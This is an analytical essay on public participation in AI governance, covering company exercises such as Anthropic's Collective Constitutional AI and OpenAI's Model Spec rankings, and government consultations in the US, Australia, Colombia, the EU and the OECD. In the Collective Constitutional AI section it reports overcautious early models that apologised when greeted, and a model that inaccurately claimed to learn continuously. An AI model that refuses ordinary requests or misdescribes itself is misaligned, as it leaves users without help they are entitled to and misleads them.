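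The public disagreement among scientists mattered even before the hearings. Sullivan had seen no reason for the city to get involved, because nobody had raised a health issue about the laboratory. If the biologists who objected had kept their dispute inside Harvard, the city would have had little information except a classified advertisement about renovations.

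## Public input run by AI companies

When OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta asks the public about its products, the company chooses the question and decides what to do with the answers. It usually also pays for the exercise and decides who can take part, whereas a government call for comment is open to anyone. Nobody outside the company has power comparable to that of the Cambridge city council, which could stop the research its review board was examining. Most of these exercises have asked how an AI model should behave.

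### OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) confined the experiments to rules "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 applicants applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winning teams found their own participants, so who took part varied by project. OpenAI lists one project on building case law for AI and another on including underserved groups in decisions. Perrigo's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (2024) reported that Colin Megill, a co-founder of the online voting platform Polis, advised the company.

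One team, Collective Dialogues, had members of the public help develop AI policies. Rappler reports that people considered the process more legitimate when it combined AI with human steps, such as expert editing or a final vote. About 85 per cent of participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to the policy. Taking part also made people more likely to think that the public could help guide AI. This is encouraging, but people may favour an exercise they have just spent time on, and their approval does not show that they wrote a good policy.

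The grants produced prototypes. OpenAI then planned a complete process for collecting outside views and using them to train its models, but did not publish a test of one until August 2025.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, to train a model on rules that members of the public had voted for. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisation presents the work as a continuation of the "Alignment Assemblies" it had started earlier that year. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in detail.

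The experiment built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. For each of many prompts, a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices steer the training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate a written list much more easily than the scattered judgements of paid raters, which companies had relied on before. But Anthropic's employees had put together the 58 principles Claude used at the time, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave the company an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values.

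A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but not race, which its tools did not track. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But reading about AI and discussing it is a much stricter requirement than having heard of ChatGPT, so the participants came from the part of the public that was already paying attention.

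#### Gathering and voting on statements

Participants used a version of Polis, which shows people one statement at a time and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They did not discuss anything with each other. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275 statements. One removed statement called for keeping AI away from people with a criminal record. That rule concerns who should have access to a model, but the organisers had asked only for rules about the model's behaviour.

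Software then placed people who had voted alike near each other on a map and divided the map into clusters. It found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members before the organisers removed invalid participants.

#### Measuring agreement across the two groups

The organisers ranked statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. For each group, it takes the probability that a randomly chosen member agrees with the statement, and it multiplies the probabilities together:

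score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. Suppose 600 people in group A and 300 in group B vote on two invented statements.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should explain things simply" | 528 (88%) | 252 (84%) | 780 of 900 (86.7%) | 0.88 × 0.84 = 0.739 |
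| "The AI should answer every question" | 588 (98%) | 192 (64%) | 780 of 900 (86.7%) | 0.98 × 0.64 = 0.627 |

Both statements have 780 supporters, but the cut-off in the experiment was 0.723, so only the first would enter the constitution. A statement with equal support in both groups needed the support of about 85 per cent of each group to reach the cut-off.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That objection is too simple, because a statement supported by 51 per cent of each group would score only 0.26. However, the measure protects only minorities that are large enough, and vote differently enough, for the software to identify them as a group. People with a rare illness would be scattered across both groups and have almost no effect on the score.

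The researchers chose the cut-off for technical rather than democratic reasons. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, because they feared training might fail on a very different list. The median statement scored 0.70, so a somewhat lower cut-off would have admitted many more.

Huang and colleagues report low polarisation and suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". The evidence for this is weak, because few people would vote against a statement that an AI should be respectful or tell the truth. Participants did divide over statements that an AI should put the common good before individual rights, or personal liberty before collective welfare. Neither was adopted, and the finished constitution left that question open.

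#### Turning statements into training principles

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader, producing 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The published process has no step in which participants approved the new wording.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. It had no equivalent of Anthropic's four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, although the organisers had asked voters about a statement on respecting non-Western perspectives. All the voters were American, but a model like Claude has users in many other countries.

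Nobody ranked the principles by importance or decided how to resolve conflicts between them, and the researchers left this to the model. For example, a principle favouring answers that follow the conversation "without filter" can conflict with one that rules out advice on breaking the law.

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The first versions were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for their harmful earlier responses, so the researchers had to give harmlessness less weight. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. The team doubted it could have done the training without close help from the method's inventors. An outside group repeating the experiment would therefore probably have needed the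 company's cooperation.

#### How the two models compared

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

A lead of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 times in 100, so any loss in harmlessness was small. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, and in their abstract they describe the models as equivalent. Their table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but their text discusses harmlessness.

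The clearest difference was on a test of social bias, which uses questions that give too little information to answer and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The model trained on public input showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

The researchers also compared how the models and Americans answered opinion polls. The model trained on the public's rules gave answers that were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. This isn't a failure, since people had asked for an impartial model, not one that shared their politics.

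None of these tests shows whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows a particular principle. Huang and colleagues give examples instead. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the publicly trained model explained why it was real, and the other model took no position. The publicly trained model also refused to tell a scary story, consistent with a principle favouring the "least scary" response. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples show that votes can change a model's behaviour but not how often they do.

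In one example, a principle chosen by public vote also led to a less accurate answer. The public constitution favoured answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on this constitution replied that it continuously learned and improved. The other model's answer, that new experiences do not change it, was more accurate. Voters could not have foreseen this from a one-line principle, so Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of how a model behaves.

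#### What Anthropic did with the results

The instructions had told participants that Anthropic would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The direct result was an experimental model. In a policy memo that December, Anthropic (2023) argued that the method increases representation, accountability and transparency. In March 2024 the company added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

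The experiment supports the claim about transparency, because Anthropic published the votes, the code and its own mistakes. It supports the claim about accountability much less, because participants could do nothing if the company ignored their rules. Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons and relies more on the model's judgement. A vote on one-line statements could not easily produce such a document, so the company would need another way to involve the public in writing it.

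### Rankings for OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution, defines how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). By February 2025, OpenAI had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, describes a fuller exercise.

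OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person received between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. This method avoided the problem with one-line principles because people judged actual answers. However, OpenAI had chosen all the prompts.

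OpenAI compared these rankings with its own rules by having an AI model read the Model Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so some of its agreement with people may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree half the time.

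OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new rules and tested whether they improved the match with people's rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

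OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They had a reasonable argument for keeping this power, since someone who ranks four answers to one political question cannot see what would happen if millions of people used the same model to produce targeted propaganda. But OpenAI could have explained that risk to the participants and asked them again. It also noted that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules, so participants had the least influence over the rules that matter most.

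OpenAI's collective alignment work counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder, because the company judges the advice. It still led to changes in the rules for models that OpenAI sells. Anthropic's experiment was much more elaborate but had only a small effect on the rules for Anthropic's commercial models. OpenAI has since described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

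### Meta's forums and Anthropic's interviews

Meta has used a format closer to a citizens' assembly. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) mentions a partnership in which the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, set up assemblies for Meta where members of the public deliberated about climate misinformation. Meta and Stanford University later held larger events, which Meta calls community forums. At one in 2023, people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Discussion gives people a chance to change their minds, which they did not get on Polis or when they ranked answers alone, but Meta does not have to follow their recommendations.

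Anthropic moved from votes to interviews. It built a tool that lets Claude conduct interviews and first tried it on 1,250 professionals, of whom 1,000 came from the general workforce and the rest were scientists and creative workers. In December 2025 the company offered an interview to Claude users around the world. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Claude asked them what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered, and what scared them. Claude also classified the answers, and Anthropic says its researchers work with the tool to validate and interpret the results. The company published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

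Open questions let the interviewees raise concerns that no researcher had thought of, so they had more freedom to frame the issue than the Polis voters did. But all the interviewees used Claude and had chosen to take part, so people who avoid AI, or who lost work because a client switched to it, were unlikely to be included. Anthropic interviewed about 80 times as many people as had voted in 2023 but gave them less influence, because the interviews did not put any rule or decision to a vote. Anthropic lists the interviews, along with dozens of focus groups and a survey of 52,000 Americans, as groundwork for tracking its progress towards its public-benefit goals.

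### Why participation inside companies rarely reaches decisions

Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, studied how AI companies used public participation in practice. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts. They concluded that companies took a piecemeal approach that gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect.

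The interviewees' accounts suggest several reasons. Participation takes time and money, and its benefits are hard to measure, so other work takes priority. One interviewee thought it less urgent than making language models truthful. Nobody was clearly responsible for it, and employees who pursued it often had to justify it to colleagues as a way of increasing revenue. When companies did consult outsiders, they usually chose subject experts over members of the public. One interviewee presented participants' views to the company and was told to "go back and get a different answer".

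General-purpose models make it harder to get useful public input. The people of Norco could say what they wanted to know about their air, and a product team can get clear answers by asking future users about a particular tool. But one interviewee recalled a public discussion of AI's benefits and harms that had no focus and, in the company's view, no useful impact.

Twelve interviews are a small sample. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations, and most of the people who accepted were already interested in participation or ethics. Groves and colleagues reason that if even these people knew of few projects, there were probably few to know about. This is plausible, although some interviewees may not have mentioned confidential work. The interviews also predate OpenAI's and Anthropic's exercises, so they cannot show whether those exercises did better.

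Two reviews look at participatory AI beyond the company exercises. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 projects for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). According to Mushkani's summary of their work in *Voices in the Loop* (2026), projects differ substantially in how much agency they give participants. Mushkani's own atlas covers 131 projects, mainly in public services, civic groups and humanitarian work. It includes only projects with a documented way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions, so user testing alone did not qualify.

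Even in these projects, people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model. Anthropic's 2023 experiment was therefore unusual in letting public votes shape training. The atlas cannot show how common participation is in AI as a whole, because Mushkani chose projects that had it. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, which may partly explain why a few countries account for so many of the projects.

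### The charge of participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that let an organisation look democratic without giving anyone influence. Sloane and colleagues, whose work Groves and colleagues discuss, add that such exercises can exploit disadvantaged people by using their unrecognised labour to improve a product. Two company interviewees raised the term themselves. Another, parodying the attitude they feared, said, "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

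OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their methods are at an early stage. Anthropic called its 2023 findings "very preliminary", and OpenAI listed the flaws of its 2025 exercise at length. Both published their data, although Groves and colleagues had found that companies had little incentive to publish anything about participation. A company interested only in its image would have been unlikely to disclose that a model apologised when someone greeted it. The charge is therefore unfair when applied to the 2023 experiment, at least as research.

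The argument that methods for public input are still immature was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. More than two years after announcing its grants, OpenAI still described its work as an "early-stage experiment". Immature methods can explain a small sample or badly chosen prompts, but not why the company keeps every final decision. Without any new technology, OpenAI could, for example, promise in advance to adopt any change with enough support across opinion groups, or else publish its reasons for refusing and put them to the same participants.

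### How a model talks and whether a company releases it

The exercises were mostly about how a model talks, including serious matters such as how it responds to someone who may be suicidal and what it tells people about politics. Members of the public are well placed to judge these things, because they can read two answers and know which they would rather receive. But none of the companies asked participants to decide whether to train a more powerful model, when to release it or how much risk of disaster to accept.

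Huang and colleagues warn that their work could do harm if it distracted people from the need for public input into how AI companies are run, or if others treated a method for choosing a chatbot's principles as a suitable way to get that input.

Companies have some good reasons not to put a release to a public vote. The decision can depend on test results that few people could interpret and that would help criminals if published. Companies consult outsiders about these risks, but mostly specialist evaluators they choose themselves. A representative group of the public could still help set a limit on risk in advance, without seeing secret test results.

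In a survey of Americans by Anthropic, only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, which suggests that many would want somebody else involved.

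## Official consultations on AI policy

Governments can make rules that bind every AI developer, and several have asked outsiders what those rules should be. They mostly used existing methods: calls for written comments, meetings with invited guests, and working groups of organisations. Officials still wrote the questions and differed widely in how they treated the answers.

### Calls for comment in the United States, Australia and Colombia

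Aaronson and Moreno compared three calls for written comments. In 2023 Australia's industry department asked how the government should support responsible AI. Early in 2024 Colombia's science ministry asked for views on a draft roadmap for ethical AI. A few weeks later the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who can download them can run and alter the model without the developer's help.

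Aaronson and Moreno note that less than 1 per cent of each population replied. The actual shares were much smaller, since 1 per cent of Australians would have been about 270,000 people. The paper gives no population figures, so the rates in this table assume 340 million Americans, 27 million Australians and 53 million Colombians.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Five weeks | Nine weeks | Nine days |
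| Comments received | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Comments per million people | 1.0 | 19 | 1.4 |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36%) | Academics (58%) |
| Share from firms or the private sector | 9% | 24% | 25% |

Some of the paper's figures for Australia differ between the text and the table. Trade associations sent 14.3 per cent of the submissions according to the text, but 6.7 per cent according to the table. The figures for government bodies are 2.69 per cent in the text and 1.3 per cent in the table, and those for anonymous individuals are 81 and 47. The text is probably wrong about the trade associations and the anonymous individuals, because 14.3 per cent is the table's figure for non-profit groups and 81 is the number of anonymous Americans. The table's counts also add up to 447, the number of submissions that Australia published.

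Australia may have had a higher rate because it allowed the most time and held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, which about 550 people attended. While the consultation was open, a royal commission also reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money back from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to comment. If so, people responded partly because they had seen how a badly designed system had harmed someone.

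A consultation can be useful even if the rate is low. One person who knew about Cambridge's wooden sewer pipes would have helped the city's review board more than a thousand people who did not. The rate matters less than whether officials reach people who know something new, and what they do with the replies.

Colombia's ministry released its draft AI roadmap two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. The ministry published the final version six days after comments closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used them. But the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, and the ministry did not identify any changes it had made in response.

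The NTIA announced its call for comments in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. In a speech on 21 March 2024, the agency's head said that it had "listened to concerns" raised in the consultation, which closed six days later. In its report that July, the agency mentioned seeking comments but did not explain how they had affected its conclusions.

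Australia's government published a response to its consultation after five months. It summarised the submissions and replied to particular ones, including those from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual. Many respondents had asked for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which did something people had asked for and said so, although it created another panel of experts. On the IAP2 spectrum, all three calls were at the "consult" level, but only Australia kept that level's promise to report how the input influenced the decision.

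### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new AI Action Plan, and the White House science office invited comments until 15 March. Mintz's *Trump administration receives 8,755 comments* (2025) gave an early count, but the government published 10,068, or about 30 for every million Americans. When the White House (2025) announced their publication, it named academia, industry groups, private organisations, and state, local and tribal governments as examples of the parties it had wanted to hear from. About 93 per cent of the comments came from individuals.

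The think tank IFP used AI to sort the comments for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). About 95 per cent of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, and many worried about artists. IFP described over 90 per cent of the individual comments as extremely short, negative and without substance. It then focused on 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them.

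That was sensible for a think tank looking for policy proposals, but it leaves out most of what the public told the government. An illustrator who writes two angry lines about companies training models on her drawings has proposed no policy, but she has told officials what she is losing and that she objects. Nobody needs a detailed proposal to be competent to say that. The number of similar comments is also limited as evidence, because people who answer an open call are not a representative sample of the country.

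The government released the plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP's *AI in every home*, published by an association of privacy professionals, compares it with the 755 comments that did not come from individuals. Several common requests appear in the plan:

- investment in AI education and in retraining workers
- more electricity and other infrastructure for AI
- cooperation between government, companies and universities, including support for open models, which Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) had reported as a popular theme

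These matches don't prove that the comments had any influence. Trump had made AI dominance his goal in January, before anybody commented, and he would probably have wanted more data centres anyway. Some parts of the plan had little basis in the comments. Few organisations had asked for action against "woke AI", for example, but the plan made it a priority. The plan also called for agencies to consider limiting a state's AI funding if its AI rules might make the money less effective.

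Organisations had often asked for a national privacy law and for safeguards on high-risk uses of AI, but the government's plan contained neither. It also did not mention copyright, the commenters' main concern, though Trump argued in his speech launching the plan that enforcing copyright should not hold back innovation. The exercise was another case of "consult", and the plan did not report what the comments on copyright had changed.

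### Nine closed meetings in the US Senate

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" at which senators heard from technology executives and others in private. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall writing to him that June to object and to ask him to hold public hearings, release the briefing materials and listen to people harmed by badly designed AI systems. He held the forums without the public or the press, and the Senate never released a full record. Tech Policy Press, an outside publication, compiled its own account.

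Defenders of closed meetings usually argue that people speak more frankly in them. A senator can admit that he doesn't know what a language model is, and an executive can concede a danger without it appearing in the next day's papers. Some security information should also stay private. These are good reasons to keep a meeting private while it is going on, but they don't justify leaving no record. At Asilomar, for example, journalists listened to the discussions and reported on them afterwards.

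Hickok and Rotenberg also think that secrecy contributed to the failure of legislation. The forums led to a report that emphasised new funding and contained little about safeguards, and bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data all failed. In their view, the press and the public never understood the proposals well enough to push for them. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. Nobody can tell from one case how much difference open hearings would have made, and Hickok and Rotenberg had opposed the format from the start. Their complaint about accountability does not depend on whether the bills passed. If an executive exaggerated a benefit or played down a risk in a closed forum, nobody outside had the chance to correct it.

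For the invited guests, the forums may have reached "involve" on the IAP2 spectrum. For everyone else they barely reached "inform".

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with additional duties for the most advanced ones. The Code of Practice sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission offers signatories a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. The drafting of the Code was one of the largest official consultations on AI policy, and one of the most consequential because the Code covers how companies should assess and reduce serious risks.

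#### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the work on the code of practice for general-purpose AI and write the text. According to the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography.

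The office also invited applications to take part, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024. The European Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, copyright owners and member states, and noted the high number of professional organisations among them. Most were therefore stakeholders, and unaffiliated citizens had little part in the process.

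Participants joined one or more of four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing the most serious risks, reducing them through technical measures, and governing them within companies. Each group was to meet three times to discuss the drafts. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, participants at the November 2024 meetings could comment aloud, question the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in online polls. If 250 people attended a two-hour meeting, each could have spoken for only about 29 seconds on average, even if the chairs said nothing.

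Most of the input therefore had to come in writing.

| Stage | Deadline for comments | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft, November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft, December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft, March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | No separate figure |

The Commission put the total at more than 1,600, so the third draft probably attracted more responses than any earlier stage. The chairs had trouble keeping up. In the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they explained that they had only recently received comments on the first draft, so they had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding essential details. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the Act's duties for these models took effect.

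#### Separate workshops for AI companies

Companies that make general-purpose models could join the working groups like everyone else, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that this was because the Code is addressed to these companies. The discussions took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with all the participants.

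The Commission was right that it needed to talk to the companies. They know which tests are feasible and how long they take, much as the AIDS activists knew what patients in a trial would put up with. Because signing was voluntary, the companies could also refuse to sign a code they disliked, which gave them far more bargaining power than any charity had.

But the arrangement gave the companies an early start. The Commission scheduled their first workshop for 23 October 2024, before the chairs had published any draft, whereas the working groups met to discuss existing drafts. People affected by a model also know things that companies don't, but they had no workshops of their own for most of the process. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) shows that the Commission was still only planning extra workshops for civil society when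 it released that draft in March 2025.

#### Risks to fundamental rights become optional

The third draft caused the biggest dispute. Under it, every company signing the Code for its most advanced models would have to assess some serious risks but could choose whether to consider others, listed in an appendix. The optional risks included those to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and the use of models to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups, called this a downgrading.

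Seven members of the European Parliament also protested, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They had led negotiations on the AI Act for their political groups or committees, and objected that assessing these risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". These elected legislators were complaining that the experts appointed to work out the law's details had changed what it covered.

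CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reports that the drafters justified the change on the grounds that other parts of the AI Act, or other laws on data protection and online platforms, were better suited to these risks. This argument has some merit, because discrimination often depends on how people use a model. An employer who uses one to rank job applicants, for example, can cause harm that its developer never foresaw.

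CDT replied that the other laws leave a gap. If a model consistently underrates applicants who write in a particular dialect, every employer that uses it would have to discover the fault separately, and few could afford the tests, while the developer could look for it once. CDT's argument is better where the fault lies in the model itself, but the drafters' is better for harms that appear only in a particular use.

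Neither side could settle the matter with technical expertise alone. Experts can estimate how often a model treats a dialect unfairly, but someone must still decide whether to put that on the list of risks that a company must examine. This is a decision about framing, and Wynne thinks every citizen should have a part in such decisions.

The final Code partly reversed earlier changes. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, thought provisions on rights had been secured and companies had won concessions. The human rights group WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed the final version as more balanced but still thought the Commission had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests.

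#### Complaints from campaigners and from industry

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the rules (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published in June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

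That month the two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports their allegation that consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. The chairs were not allowed to have financial interests of this kind, so if the allegation was right, the Commission had applied a stricter rule to the people who signed the text than to those who helped them prepare it.

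Others objected to particular chapters. Newspaper publishers said it was not enough to ask AI companies to make their "best efforts" not to use articles without permission, because copyright law requires them to succeed (Euronews, 2025). The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the four working groups, warned that the third draft would require companies to disclose little more than their contact details.

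Industry groups also criticised the drafts. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient and complained that it required too much reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, calls the second draft overly prescriptive and describes the working groups as led by civil society.

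Both sides had a reason to complain whatever happened, because the chairs had more drafts to write, so their complaints don't show that the process was fair. The changes to the text are better evidence. Between the second draft and the third, after Meta and others had objected, the obligations became lighter in several places. That fits the campaigners' account, but the chairs may simply have found some of the objections convincing, and the campaigners had no access to their discussions.

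The Commission defended the process by saying that independent experts had written the Code, that every kind of stakeholder had been able to comment on each draft, and that the companies needed workshops because they would have to apply the Code. It also said the Code could not create duties beyond those in the Act. In June, the two campaign groups said the Commission had not responded to their April criticism about conflicts of interest, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

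The process reached "involve" for the organisations that took part, because they worked on the text over several rounds instead of commenting once on a finished proposal. The companies' workshops brought them closer to "collaborate". Citizens who belonged to no organisation could read the drafts, which is "inform".

### The OECD's consultation on risk thresholds

In July 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, opened an online consultation on risk thresholds for AI. A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a company has to do something, such as add safeguards or stop. Companies and governments had promised to set thresholds, but few had explained how they would choose them. The OECD extended the consultation's deadline from September to 1 October.

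In its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024), the OECD asked which publications people had found useful and whether thresholds should depend on computing power, meaning the amount of calculation used to train a model. It also asked what other kinds of threshold would be valuable, how to set and measure them, what to require of systems that crossed them, and what else it should consider. It did not ask how much risk was acceptable, though respondents could have volunteered an answer, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths each year.

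#### Who answered

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report that 45 people took part in the OECD's consultation. Their appendix lists 47 entries, and two anonymous entries may account for the difference. Anyone who logged in could reply, and one respondent used the name Herp Derpingson. But the OECD advertised the consultation mainly by blog post, email and LinkedIn, and many of the other names are familiar in AI policy.

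Respondents to the OECD consultation on AI risk thresholds included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Francesca Rossi, who co-chaired the OECD group behind the consultation. CAIDP also replied, as it had to the EU. The App Association, a trade body for small technology firms, submitted its *Response to the OECD consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024). Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker had each written one of the three publications that respondents most often recommended.

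The OECD had surveyed experts separately, and the consultation was meant to add views the survey had missed. Schuett and colleagues say three people took part in both, but four names appear on both of their lists. The true overlap could be larger, since most of the experts stayed anonymous.

Respondents gave useful answers on technical points. Twenty-five called computing power an imperfect guide to risk, and 26 thought that thresholds based on it should only supplement other kinds of threshold. Fourteen wanted thresholds to take account of where a system is used and how many people it reaches. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

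#### What the experts thought of public input

The survey went to 379 experts, and 166 took part. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They also rated whose input the process should include.

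| Source of input | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The experts favoured all six, but they put the public last and affected people just below AI companies, even though they strongly agreed that companies might play down risks (1.44). Some worried that the public, including the people most affected, often lacked the technical knowledge to contribute much.

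That worry is reasonable for technical work, such as checking a test of a model's hacking skills, but setting a limit on risk also means deciding what people should have to tolerate.

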